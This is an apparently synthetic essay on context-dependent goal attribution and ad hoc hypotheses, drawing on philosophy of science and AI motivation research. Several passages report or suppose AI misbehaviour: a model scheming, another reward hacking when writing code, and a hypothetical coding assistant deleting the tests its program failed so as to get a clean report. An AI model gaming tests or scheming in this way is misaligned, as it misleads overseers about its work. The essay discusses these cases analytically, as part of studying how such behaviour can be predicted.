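# Ex ante and post hoc contexts in goal attribution

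## Goals that depend on context, and the rule about choosing contexts

Goal attribution is the practice of explaining and predicting a system's behaviour by saying what the system is trying to bring about. People often do this with animals and machines as well as with each other, as when they say that a cat wants to go out or that a chess program is after the queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the wider habit the intentional stance. It means treating the system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, working out what such an agent would do, and expecting the system to do that. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps an observer predict what bears will do when the climate changes, whether or not the bear has a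 theory of food supply.

This ties goals to prediction, more closely in some accounts than in others. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a version from the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) treats this as a matter of degree, so that a system has a mental state to the extent that attributing that state to it helps us predict it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues that turns the idea into a measurement. In their example, a mouse in a maze with some cheese is scored on how well its turns fit the hypothesis that it is doing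 its best to get the cheese. The score is lowest if the mouse turns at random and highest if it always takes the uniquely best turn.

Rajcic and Søgaard then consider a maze without cheese. Every path there serves a cheese-seeker equally well, so a random walk and a determined search look the same. The measure assigns a score of zero, but zero is also the best score any behaviour could earn, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese. More generally, a goal attribution has content only if some behaviour would count against it.

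### Letting the goal vary

A single goal often describes a trained system's behaviour poorly across different contexts. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network that had learned to solve mazes by trial and reward. In some mazes it went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner. The cheese had always been near that corner during training. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose between pairs of options, sometimes in answer to a bare question and sometimes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The choices varied enough with the task that Trhlik and colleagues describe a "context-indexed family of stances". A preference that predicts one kind of behaviour may also predict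 little about another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites work in which language models' measured preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks.

The obvious repair is to let the goal depend on the situation. A context variable is a feature of the situation that is supposed to affect which goal the system pursues. An index rule takes a description of a situation and returns the goal that is active in it. A set of goals together with an index rule is a context-indexed goal model. If *S* is the set of possible situations and *G* the set of goals, the index rule is a function *i* from *S* to *G*, and the prediction for a situation *s* is the action that best serves *i*(*s*), given what the system knows and can do. Shard theory, the subject of *Exploring shard-like behavior*,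 starts from a similar idea, that an agent trained by reward is a collection of "contextually activated decision influences".

A system's behaviour can change between situations without its goal changing. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, distinguish sparse motivations from context-dependent ones. A system with a sparse motivation always cares about something but can act on it only in some situations, while a system with a context-dependent motivation cares about it only in some situations. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, the language model Claude 3 Opus schemed for animal welfare in some settings and for long-run harmlessness in others, but Mallen and Shlegeris allow that it may have cared about both all along.

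### A robot in six rooms

Suppose that a cleaning robot works its way through a house over several days, and that its owner keeps a log.

| Room | Battery on entering | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 92% | tidied |
| Hall | 71% | tidied |
| Study | 48% | tidied |
| Bathroom | 27% | returned to its charger |
| Living room | 85% | tidied |
| Bedroom | 19% | returned to its charger |

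"It wants a tidy house" fails in two rooms, and "it wants to be at its charger" fails in four. So the owner tries a model with both goals, which also needs an index rule.

One candidate is that the robot wants tidiness wherever it tidied and the charger wherever it returned to it. This is post hoc indexing, because the owner assigns each room to a goal by looking at what the robot did there. Another candidate is that the robot seeks the charger when its battery is below 30% and tidiness otherwise. If the owner found this rule in the manual before the robot's first outing, it is an ex ante specification.

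Both accounts fit what the robot did in all six rooms. With two possible actions in each room, the robot could have produced 2⁶, or 64, different logs. The post hoc account would have fitted any of them, whereas the 30% rule, given these battery readings, fits only the log that the robot actually produced. Choice theory has a general proof that labels chosen as freely as the post hoc account's can fit any behaviour.

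Now suppose the robot reaches a seventh room, the nursery, with its battery at 24%. The 30% rule implies that the robot will go to its charger. If it tidies the nursery instead, the rule is wrong as stated. The owner could save it by adding "except in nurseries", the sort of exception that philosophers of science call an ad hoc hypothesis. The post hoc account implies nothing about what the robot will do in the nursery. An entry for the room will be added only after the robot has acted, and it will be correct whatever the robot did.

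The owner can make the post hoc account more respectable by copying the rooms into a list: tidiness in the kitchen, hall, study and living room, the charger in the bathroom and bedroom. The list still comes from the behaviour, but it now commits the owner to predictions about the robot's next round. If the robot enters the kitchen with 15% left, the list implies that it will tidy and the 30% rule implies that it will leave. The owner still has no basis for a prediction about the nursery, which is not on the list.

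Another explanation needs no index rule. The robot may have the single goal of keeping the house tidy for as long as possible, and charge only because it can't clean with a dead battery. Its behavior in the six rooms would be the same under either explanation. But suppose it had one small room left and 25% battery, which was more than enough to finish. A robot with the single goal might well finish the room before charging, while one following the 30% rule would charge first.

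The neurophysiologist Grey Walter built a similar machine in the middle of the last century. Elsie, one of his "tortoises", had a light-sensitive eye and two vacuum-tube amplifiers that drove its motors. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, the tortoises moved around near a lighted recharging hutch until their batteries ran low, and then went in. Walter's explanation was that a weak battery lowered the gain of the circuit, so that strong light no longer made the machine turn away. Anyone who accepts that explanation can work out an index rule for Elsie from the wiring, without watching it move.

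### What "independently" might mean

The difference between the owner's two accounts suggests a rule that whoever draws up the contexts must fix them independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. "Independently" can mean at least three things here.

On the timing reading, someone must choose the context variables and the index rule before the behaviour happens. On the data reading, they can choose them at any time but must not use the record of that behaviour. On the computability reading, only the finished rule matters, and anyone must be able to use it to work out which goal is active from a description of the situation that leaves out the response.

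Philosophers of evidence have long distinguished when a fact became known from whether it was used to construct a hypothesis. Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, lists three senses in which a fact can be novel for a hypothesis: nobody knew it yet (temporal novelty), no available hypothesis already predicted it, or nobody used it in constructing the hypothesis (use-novelty). The computability reading matches none of these. It concerns the form of a rule, so an inspector could apply it without knowing who wrote the rule or when.

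Four ways of reaching a rule for the robot show how the readings differ. The entries concern the six rooms in the log.

| How the rule came about | Timing | Data | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run, the owner copies "charger below 30%" from the manual | yes | yes | yes |
| After the run, the owner draws a line at 30% because it separates the rooms | no | no | yes |
| After the run, an engineer who has seen the log derives 30% from the circuit diagram | no | yes | yes |
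| Before the first run, the owner writes "it wants whatever it turns out to head for" | yes | yes | no |

Any cut-off above 27% and up to 48% would separate the rooms in the log equally well, so the owner could have chosen many values other than 30%. A room entered at 35% would test that choice, but 30% is still a definite rule about batteries. The owner used the bathroom entry to draw the line, and drew it before the robot reached the nursery, the seventh room. The same rule therefore satisfies all three readings for the nursery, but not for the bathroom. Since a rule is independent only in relation to a particular stretch of behaviour, any claim that it is independent has to specify the stretch.

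The engineer's account is hard to check. Although she knew how the robot had behaved, she says she took the figure from the wiring alone. That may be true, but if the diagram allowed any figure from 20% to 45%, the log may have influenced her choice of 30% without her noticing. One attraction of preregistration, the practice of depositing a time-stamped plan before a study begins, is that a date is easier to verify than someone's reasoning.

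The last rule in the table was written before there was anything to observe, yet it is the same as the post hoc account. *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) makes the classic complaint about explanations of this form. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky asked what Skinner would have said if the person had said "Tilted" or "Clashes with the wallpaper" instead. Skinner could only have named some other property of the painting, and objects have as many properties as we have descriptions for them. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, so we cannot use the stimulus to predict the response.

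A context defined by a measurable physical quantity can also depend on the response. One example is the rule "it seeks the charger when its battery level is rising". The robot has a gauge for its battery level, but the level rises only once the robot has docked, so the owner cannot identify the context until the behaviour has occurred.

Computability alone also doesn't prevent a rule from being tailored to the log. The six battery readings are all different, so a rule that mentions only the battery could match any of the 64 logs by treating each reading separately (charger at 27% and 19%, tidiness at 48%, and so on). If the owner allows only rules of the form "charger below some cut-off", these rules together match only seven of the logs. Smolin and Wilder face the same problem with beliefs. They represent a language model's degree of belief as a single number, and they note that one real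 number could encode arbitrary behaviour if the mapping from number to action were free enough. So they restrict the mapping, for instance by requiring that a stronger belief never make the matching action less likely.

### The rooms nobody has seen

This matters because people want goal models for predicting behavior, not only for summarizing the log. The owner already has the log and wants to know whether to leave the robot alone in the nursery. People who build or regulate AI systems are in the same position on a larger scale. Bellot and colleagues say that the reason to attribute goals to such systems is that it allows reasonable predictions in new situations, including ones where nobody could carry out a full safety evaluation.

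Such predictions are hard even when the goal is known and never changes. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical system that chooses between two treatments, knows exactly how each works out for its current patients, and always aims for the best average outcome. A doctor then wants to use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that the system might have learned, both consistent with everything observed in the original patients. For the new patients, one model gives the treatments average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.4, so the system's choice depends on which model it learned. An observer who has only the original patients' records cannot predict that choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that, in more favourable cases, the records let an observer rule out some choices.

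*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists assumptions under which experiments could in principle identify a goal from behaviour alone: the observer sees everything, the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design new environments at will. Smith and colleagues point out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at an animal's goals, so a biologist can hold the goal fixed and infer the beliefs. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are in doubt, and the beliefs shift with context far more than an animal's do. An observer who chooses context labels after seeing the behaviour can therefore make a proposed goal fit whatever the model did.

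Predicting a model's goal therefore depends on the index rule. *From personas to intentions*, an essay on the study of AI motivations, calls for this kind of knowledge: whether a model's drive to be helpful gives way to its drive to avoid harm, and where the boundary lies. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a language model, produced by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, that cares about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task) when it is writing code and behaves well when it is chatting. The two settings are clear, but the description doesn't specify which one applies when a user, halfway through a friendly conversation, pastes in a broken script and asks for help. Someone whose index rule is stated in terms of the situation, such as "coding means that the model can run tests", can work out which goal to expect before the model replies, while someone who sorted the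 earlier sessions by whether the model had cheated has to see the reply first.

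## Ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses in science

Adding "except in nurseries" to a rule about a cleaning robot rescues the rule from one failed prediction. Scientists often rescue their theories in a similar way, and some have made great discoveries by doing so. Philosophers of science call bad rescues ad hoc, but they disagree about what makes a rescue bad.

Theories need rescuing in this way because they rarely yield predictions by themselves. *Moving Too Fast*, a paper on what makes a hypothesis ad hoc, gives the example of testing Newton's law of gravitation against the moon's motion. Anyone doing this needs the moon's distances from the earth and the sun, and works them out partly by assuming that light travels in straight lines. Such assumptions are auxiliary hypotheses. If *H* is the theory, *A* the auxiliaries and *P* the prediction, then *P* follows from *H* and *A* together. If *P* is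 false, it follows only that *H* and *A* are not both true.

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem discussed an old dispute about light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles. From this and assumptions about how air and water push and pull on the projectiles, they derived that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found the reverse and concluded that the projectile theory was wrong. Duhem replied that the experiment had revealed an error in the group of assumptions without showing where it was. Physicists could have built a projectile theory to fit Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble. He compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from the state of the whole patient, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out the wheels and examine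 them one by one.

A physicist can always blame an auxiliary, but she may not be able to find a better one. Grünbaum objects in *The duhemian argument* that logic does not guarantee a non-trivial replacement for *A* that would let *H* account for what happened, so someone has to find one in each case. In goal attribution, however, a trivial replacement is always available, since an observer can say of any surprising action that the system wanted something else on that occasion.

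### Neptune and Vulcan

The standard illustration, which also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, is the discovery of Neptune. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory implied it should. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets. Each used the discrepancies in Uranus's orbit to calculate the position of an eighth planet that would cause them. In 1846, observers found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier had predicted.

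Le Verrier later found a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly over the years, and Newton's theory left a small part of the shift unexplained. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) gives the modern figure for this part as 43 arcseconds per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. In his 1859 report, quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, Le Verrier suggested that a planet or a group of smaller ones inside Mercury's orbit could be responsible. The planet, which astronomers came to call Vulcan, seemed for a while to have been found. In December 1859, according to Science Friday's *Discovering Planet Vulcan*, an amateur named Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had observed it in March. But astronomers who searched near the sun during eclipses found nothing, and Einstein's general theory of relativity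 eventually accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

*Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall, 2003) argues that Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan were methodologically alike. He made both to save Newton's theory after observations had conflicted with it, and he used those observations to calculate where astronomers should look for a planet no one had yet seen. The difference was that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. If Neptune was a respectable hypothesis, then an ad hoc hypothesis cannot be bad merely because it was proposed after the data, and an index rule proposed after a system misbehaves may be sound.

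Worrall contrasts both planets with a hypothesis from pseudoscience. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that a comet, which later became the planet Venus, had passed close to the earth in ancient times and caused such events as the parting of the Red Sea. Other peoples who kept records should have noticed catastrophes on that scale, but several recorded nothing of the kind. Velikovsky attributed this omission to collective amnesia caused by the trauma of the events. Astronomers could look for Vulcan in the sky, but the only evidence that a people had suffered from amnesia was the omission from their otherwise good records, which the amnesia was supposed to explain. Inferring the amnesia from that omission is post hoc indexing, with cultures in place of situations.

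### Testability

Karl Popper thought that scientific theories must be open to refutation, and he would have faulted Velikovsky's hypothesis of collective amnesia for lacking testable content. On his account, a hypothesis is ad hoc if the only way to test it is by the result it was introduced to explain. The hypothesis that Neptune existed was not ad hoc in this sense, because a planet of that mass should also disturb the orbits of planets besides Uranus and be visible through a telescope.

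Popper's main example of failure was the contraction hypothesis. Physicists in the late nineteenth century believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent two beams of light along paths at right angles and back again, expecting the earth's motion through the ether to delay one of them, but the beams arrived together. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald independently proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in their direction of motion by just enough to cancel the delay. *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (Schindler, 2017) documents that Einstein called this proposal ad hoc and that Lorentz himself admitted it was somewhat artificial.

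Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that Popper's example, the contraction hypothesis, had a further testable consequence, which concerned the speed of the apparatus rather than its orientation. The Kennedy–Thorndike experiment had already refuted the hypothesis. Popper conceded the point but maintained that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's theory. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, adds that untestable hypotheses need not be ad hoc. Nobody can currently test string theory, but to his knowledge nobody calls it ad hoc for that reason.

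An even simpler objection is that testable content is easy to add. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, imagines someone who explains thunderbolts by saying that Zeus throws them when he is angry, and then adds that objects near the earth's surface fall with an acceleration of about 9.81 metres per second squared. The combined hypothesis is testable, and its second half is true, but the addition does not improve the explanation of thunderbolts.

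Popper also hoped to measure the difference between good and bad rescues by showing that a good one increases the theory's content. Worrall explains that Grünbaum thought this could not work because the assumption of eight planets contradicts the assumption of seven, so the new system cannot contain everything that followed from the old one. The old system made the bold claim that there was no planet where Neptune is. Someone who replaces "it always pursues goal A" with "it pursues goal B in some contexts" likewise gives up some predictions to make others.

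Imre Lakatos, who thought of science as a competition between long-running research programmes, distinguished three ways in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc. It may make no new predictions, make new predictions that nobody has confirmed, or fail to fit the programme's guiding ideas about how to develop its theory. Smid objects that "ad hoc" does not seem to have several senses. We can say that Lorentz proposed an ad hoc solution to a problem in physics and that Tarski proposed one to a problem in logic, without seeming to pun. This objection is not decisive, because one word can cover several faults. A more serious problem is that, under the second criterion, Le Verrier's hypothesis of Neptune was ad hoc until a telescope found the planet, and his hypothesis of Vulcan is still ad hoc because Vulcan was never found, although he reasoned in the same way about both.

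### Support, coherence and explanation

According to Schindler, Grünbaum concluded that an ad hoc hypothesis may have further consequences, but that when people judge it ad hoc, they either have no evidence for those consequences or know them to be false. Many philosophers have followed him in looking for independent support for a hypothesis. Neptune is again a problem for this view. Before its discovery, the only evidence for the planet was the orbit of Uranus, yet the philosopher Jarrett Leplin found no sign that astronomers of the time considered the hypothesis ad hoc.

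Some hypotheses also gain support too easily. Smid discusses a parapsychologist who holds that psychic powers fail in the presence of sceptics. Anyone can check whether a sceptic is present before the demonstration begins, so the context isn't defined by the result. Every failure in front of a new sceptic then fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis still looks ad hoc, and an obvious reason is that people without psychic powers would fail in front of sceptics too.

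In Smid's summary, Leplin counts a hypothesis as ad hoc only if it has no evidence apart from the experiment that prompted it, no application outside that experiment and no independent theoretical support. The theory must also have other problems that seem connected to the one the hypothesis addresses, so that a satisfactory solution to any of them would help with the rest. Smid and Schindler both object to this last condition, because a theory's defenders can give an ad hoc answer to a problem even if it is the only one the theory faces.

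Schindler proposes judging whether a hypothesis is ad hoc by its coherence. A hypothesis introduced to save a theory from contrary data is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its negation. His example is that Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. In Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, astronomers had to stipulate that the small circles on which these planets moved were always centred on the line from the earth to the sun. Nothing in the theory gave a reason for this. In Copernicus's system, the two planets circled the sun inside the earth's orbit, so they could never appear far from the sun.

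The coherence account deals well with Neptune. Newton's theory gave astronomers a reason to expect another planet once they knew Uranus was off course, so the hypothesis was never ad hoc. Schindler also uses coherence to explain why physicists remained unhappy with the Higgs mechanism, which accounts for the masses of particles, even after they discovered the Higgs particle. The mechanism had many quantities whose values physicists had to take from experiment, and the discovery gave them no theoretical reason for those values.

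A hypothesis can be both ad hoc and true. Copernicus's system implied that the nearer stars should seem to shift as the earth moved, but nobody could see this shift. He answered that the stars were much farther away than people thought. He was right, but Schindler classes his answer as ad hoc because it did not cohere with the accepted theories of the time. Coherence with an accepted theory therefore supports a hypothesis only as far as the theory is reliable. Explanations of a trained system's goals have to cohere with a theory of how training produces goals, which is much less secure than Newton's theory was in 1846.

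Other writers have concluded that ad hocness is a matter of taste. The historian Gerald Holton noticed that physicists described ad hoc hypotheses as "artificial" or "contrived", and that one physicist might accept a hypothesis that another rejected. Schindler replies that scientists who disagree about this may be mistaken, and that if ad hoc hypotheses were as good as any others, people could patch up any theory.

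Because of this disagreement, Votsis doesn't try to define "ad hoc" and instead defines one fault that many ad hoc hypotheses share. He calls it monstrousness, after Frankenstein's monster, because the parts of such a hypothesis don't belong together. Roughly, two parts are disjointed if they have no true or partly true consequence in common, if the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other, and if together they imply no further basic fact that neither implies alone. The same must hold for all their own relevant consequences. The monstrousness of a hypothesis is the number of disjointed pairs of parts divided by the total number of pairs, with both numbers summed over every way of dividing its content in two. Evidence for one part of a monstrous hypothesis doesn't support the others. For example, seeing lightning supports the claim that there is lightning but not the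 part of the hypothesis about Zeus. Votsis admits that nobody can use the measure as it stands, because it depends on objective probabilities that we have little access to.

Smid argues that ad hoc hypotheses are faulty because they fail to explain, and his main example has the same form as a goal that depends on context. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone who believes that all bread nourishes could say that all bread nourishes except the bread in that village at that time. This is true, but it does not explain why that bread was different. The alternative is to say that the bread contained ergot, a poison, and that poisoned bread does not nourish. Smid defines a solution as ad hoc if it fails to identify how the problem arose, or if it has no good explanation to support it, provided that it is reasonable to ask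 for these things. This proviso is the weak point of the definition, because Smid says that he has no theory of when such a demand is reasonable. A historian may be content to know that ergot is poisonous, while a chemist will want to know why.

### What scientists themselves think

Most of these arguments appeal to what a few physicists and astronomers thought about a few famous cases. Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, recruited through email lists, social media and heads of department. All had a PhD or were studying for one. They answered three questions on the subject. The first was whether known phenomena that a theory explains or new phenomena that it correctly predicts are better evidence for it. The second was whether scientists may use ad hoc hypotheses. The third stated that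 ad hoc hypotheses are introduced to save a theory from refutation, and asked how far respondents agreed with four statements about how else to recognise one.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |
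| Never use ad hoc hypotheses | 26.2% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| Use them under certain circumstances | 54.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% |
| They are nothing to worry about | 19.6% | 12.5% | 19.8% |
| Agree: they have no independent empirical support | 60.3% | 59.6% | 67.5% |
| Agree: they have many free parameters | 54.2% | 59.3% | 51.2% |
| Agree: they are not testable | 50.9% | 48.2% | 44.2% |
| Agree: they don't cohere well with what we know | 43.5% | 40% | 39.5% |

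(A free parameter is a quantity that the theory leaves open, so that scientists can set it to fit the data.)

The groups differed most on the first question, where social scientists were much less inclined to favour new phenomena. Schindler suggests that they may undervalue prediction, or that they study things so complicated that they are hard to predict reliably. On the third question, the groups differed significantly only over coherence, which natural scientists found more plausible than philosophers did. Schindler himself holds a coherence view of ad hocness, but the coherence statement received the least agreement in all three groups. Untestability, Popper's criterion, received the most disagreement.

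People who chose "under certain circumstances" could say which circumstances they meant. Natural and social scientists most often mentioned hypotheses that help to develop a new theory. Others accepted an ad hoc hypothesis if it was testable or temporary, if there was no alternative, or if its author acknowledged that it was ad hoc.

The survey is better evidence of how scientists use the term than of what is wrong with the hypotheses. Respondents may have been unusually interested in such questions, and Schindler grants that what scientists say may not match what they do. He also left out use-novelty, the idea that the evidence supporting a hypothesis should not have been used to build it, partly because he feared respondents would not understand it.

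### Goal B in contexts of type T

Suppose the goal of a coding assistant usually seems to be writing programs that work (goal A), but in nine of its first sixty sessions it deleted the tests that its program had failed. Its developers keep the original description and add the auxiliary hypothesis that the system pursues goal B, a clean test report, in contexts of type T. They might define T in any of the following ways.

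- **Whatever brings it out:** T is any session in which something brings out goal B.
- **Surnames, untested:** T is any session in which the user's surname begins with a vowel. This picks out exactly the nine sessions, and the developers found it by searching the log.
- **Surnames, tested:** T is the same, and the rule has since been right about twenty new sessions.
- **Permissions, untested:** T is any session in which the assistant may edit the test files. This also picks out the nine sessions, and the training records show that the assistant earned reward for passing tests even when it had tampered with them. There have been no new sessions.

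For Popper, T has to yield predictions about sessions other than the nine. Lakatos would also want some of those predictions to come true, and would want T to be the kind of feature that the developers' general approach leads them to look for. I take that approach here to be the idea that training shapes goals. Grünbaum would require evidence beyond the nine sessions. Leplin would call the hypothesis ad hoc only if T had no evidence, no further uses and no theoretical support, and the assistant also had other faults that seem to be connected with this one. Schindler would ask whether anything we know about the assistant gives us a reason to expect B rather than A in T. Votsis would ask whether the parts of the claim bear on each other, so that evidence for one is evidence for the rest. Smid would want T to identify what led the assistant to delete the tests, and would want an explanation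 of how it had that effect.

| Account | Whatever brings it out | Surnames, untested | Surnames, tested | Permissions, untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | ad hoc | not ad hoc | not ad hoc | not ad hoc |
| Lakatos | ad hoc: no new predictions | ad hoc: none confirmed, poor fit | ad hoc: poor fit | ad hoc: none confirmed |
| Grünbaum | ad hoc | ad hoc | not ad hoc | ad hoc |
| Leplin | ad hoc if there are connected faults | ad hoc if there are connected faults | not ad hoc | not ad hoc |
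| Schindler | ad hoc | ad hoc | ad hoc | not ad hoc |
| Votsis | probably monstrous | depends on whether surnames matter | same as before the test | less monstrous if permissions matter |
| Smid | ad hoc | ad hoc | ad hoc | not ad hoc |

Apart from Leplin's extra condition and Votsis's caution, the accounts agree about the first version. It has the same defect as Velikovsky's amnesia hypothesis, because nobody can tell whether a session belongs to T until the assistant has deleted something.

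The surname rule is acceptable on Popper's account even before anyone has tested it, because it makes predictions about new users. The other accounts differ mainly in the last two columns. The surname rule, which has passed a test, does better on Grünbaum's account, while the permission rule, which has a reason behind it, does better on Schindler's and Smid's. On Votsis's measure, the surname rule has the same score before and after the test, because the score depends on how the assistant works and not on what anyone has observed.

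The tested surname rule is a good choice for someone who wants predictions. Suppose that five of the twenty new users had surnames beginning with a vowel, and that the assistant deleted tests in exactly those five sessions. If surnames made no difference and the assistant deleted tests at random in 15% of sessions, the chance of getting exactly this pattern would be 0.15⁵ × 0.85¹⁵, or about 1 in 150,000. A developer therefore has good reason to rely on the rule tomorrow, even if it is ad hoc in Schindler's or Smid's sense. She should be more careful about using it in a different company. Perhaps the users with those surnames all work in one office, where the assistant happens to have permission to edit tests, and the rule will fail as soon as the office changes its settings. The permission rule would still hold after that change if the developers are right about the training, but they have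 not yet tested it on any new sessions.

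## Whether evidence counts for more when the hypothesis came first

The developers of the coding assistant found their surname rule by searching a log of sixty sessions, and the rule then held for twenty new ones. Most people would say the new sessions are better evidence for the rule than the old ones. Philosophers call this view predictivism. A hypothesis accommodates a piece of evidence if somebody designed it to fit that evidence, and predicts the evidence if it fits without having been designed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts something surprising cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

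Mayo (1996) points out in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* that ordinary intuitions conflict on this question. Within a day of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Few people believed them, because the news had already reported the explosion. Yet the investigators' hypothesis was a good one, even though it also came after the evidence. Within a week, they had used a piece of mangled steel from the scene to identify the man who rented the van.

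### From dates to use

Popper and Lakatos at first treated novelty as a matter of time, so a fact could count in a theory's favour only if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. This rule wrongly excludes the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the shift for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it, but physicists still regarded it as strong support for his theory.

Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was meant to solve. Alan Musgrave objected that support would then depend on the theorist's aims, so two scientists who reached the same theory by different routes could have different amounts of evidence for it. Worrall therefore asked whether the theorist had used the fact to construct the theory, a test known as use-novelty.

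It can be hard to find out which facts a theorist used to build a theory. A theorist who knows a fact may tailor a theory to it without noticing, so Michael Gardner preferred to ask what the theorist knew. Philosophers can disagree even about well-documented cases. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light accounted for the fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge, which physicists had already observed. According to Mayo, Worrall counts the fringes as use-novel for Fresnel's theory, while Ronald Giere says that the fringes shaped the theory, because Fresnel would not have considered one that got them wrong.

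In his later work, Worrall asks whether the theorist needed the fact, regardless of whether she used it. This helps with the engineer who said she took her 30% figure from the circuit diagram, not the robot's log. An inspector can't check her memory but can check whether the diagram alone yields 30%. If it does, she didn't need the log.

### Fixing a boundary with the data

Giere concluded that the facts used to build a hypothesis are no evidence for it, because they never had a chance to refute it. This is too strict, since scientists often have no other sensible way of filling in a theory's details. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, describes a nineteenth-century physicist who already accepts that light consists of waves and wants to know the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. She shines the light through two narrow slits and measures the distance *X* from the fringe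 at the centre of the pattern to the next one. If the slits are a distance *d* apart and the screen is a distance *D* away, the wave theory implies that the wavelength is

λ = *dX* / √(*X*² + *D*²)

With slits half a millimetre apart and a screen one metre away, a fringe 1.18 millimetres from the centre gives a wavelength of about 590 nanometres.

If light is a wave, this measurement is excellent evidence that the wavelength is 590 nanometres. Worrall calls this support conditional. The measurement doesn't support the wave theory itself, because a different distance would have given a different wavelength. The theory gains support when the physicist uses the 590-nanometre figure to predict the pattern from a single slit and the prediction comes true.

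Worrall treats fossils the same way. Some creationists say that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. Anyone who is sure of that date has good reason to accept the patterns as part of the creation. But creationists could have written any other patterns into the story just as easily, so the fossils do not support the story.

A context-indexed goal model also has a general part, that the system pursues different goals in different contexts, and a detail to fill in, which is where the boundary between the contexts lies. If the robot's owner assumes that the robot switches from tidiness to charging at some battery level, the log is good evidence about where that level lies. It is not evidence that the robot has two goals, because a robot whose only goal was a tidy house could have produced the same log.

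Worrall's rule against counting data twice still needs a qualification, because the same data can be used to fill in the details of a model and to favour it over a rival. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, discuss a climate study that used measurements of humidity from 1973 to 2003 to compare two models. One model included human and natural influences on the climate, and the other only natural ones. The researchers used the measurements both to estimate how strong the influences were and to conclude that the second model could not explain the trend, since it did not fit well enough whatever strengths they gave the natural influences.

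Gerhard Schurz, whose view Steele and Werndl describe, holds that a theory gains nothing from being fitted to data if it would have fitted any data equally well, but may gain something if some data would have ruled it out. The claim that each room has its own goal could have fitted all 64 possible logs of the robot's six rooms. The claim that there is a cut-off could have fitted only seven, so the owner learns something from finding that a cut-off fits.

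### Severe tests

Mayo thinks that people who insist on use-novelty are really after what she calls severity. On her account, data are good evidence for a hypothesis if they fit it and so good a fit would have been very improbable if the hypothesis were false. She traces the ban on using the same data to build and test a hypothesis to an ambiguity in the claim that a hypothesis built from data will fit them "no matter what". The claim is true if it means "whatever the data are", but often false if it means "whether or not the hypothesis is true".

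Her simplest example is the average SAT score of the students in her logic class. She adds up the scores, divides by the number of students and gets 1121. Different scores could have given her another figure that fitted equally well, but she could not have got 1121 if the average had been something else. Similarly, pollsters who find that 45% of their sample approve of the president may infer that between 42% and 48% of the population do. They have built the interval around the data, but the method may still be right 95% of the time. A pollster who always announced that at least half the country approved would be unreliable whether or not she had looked at the sample.

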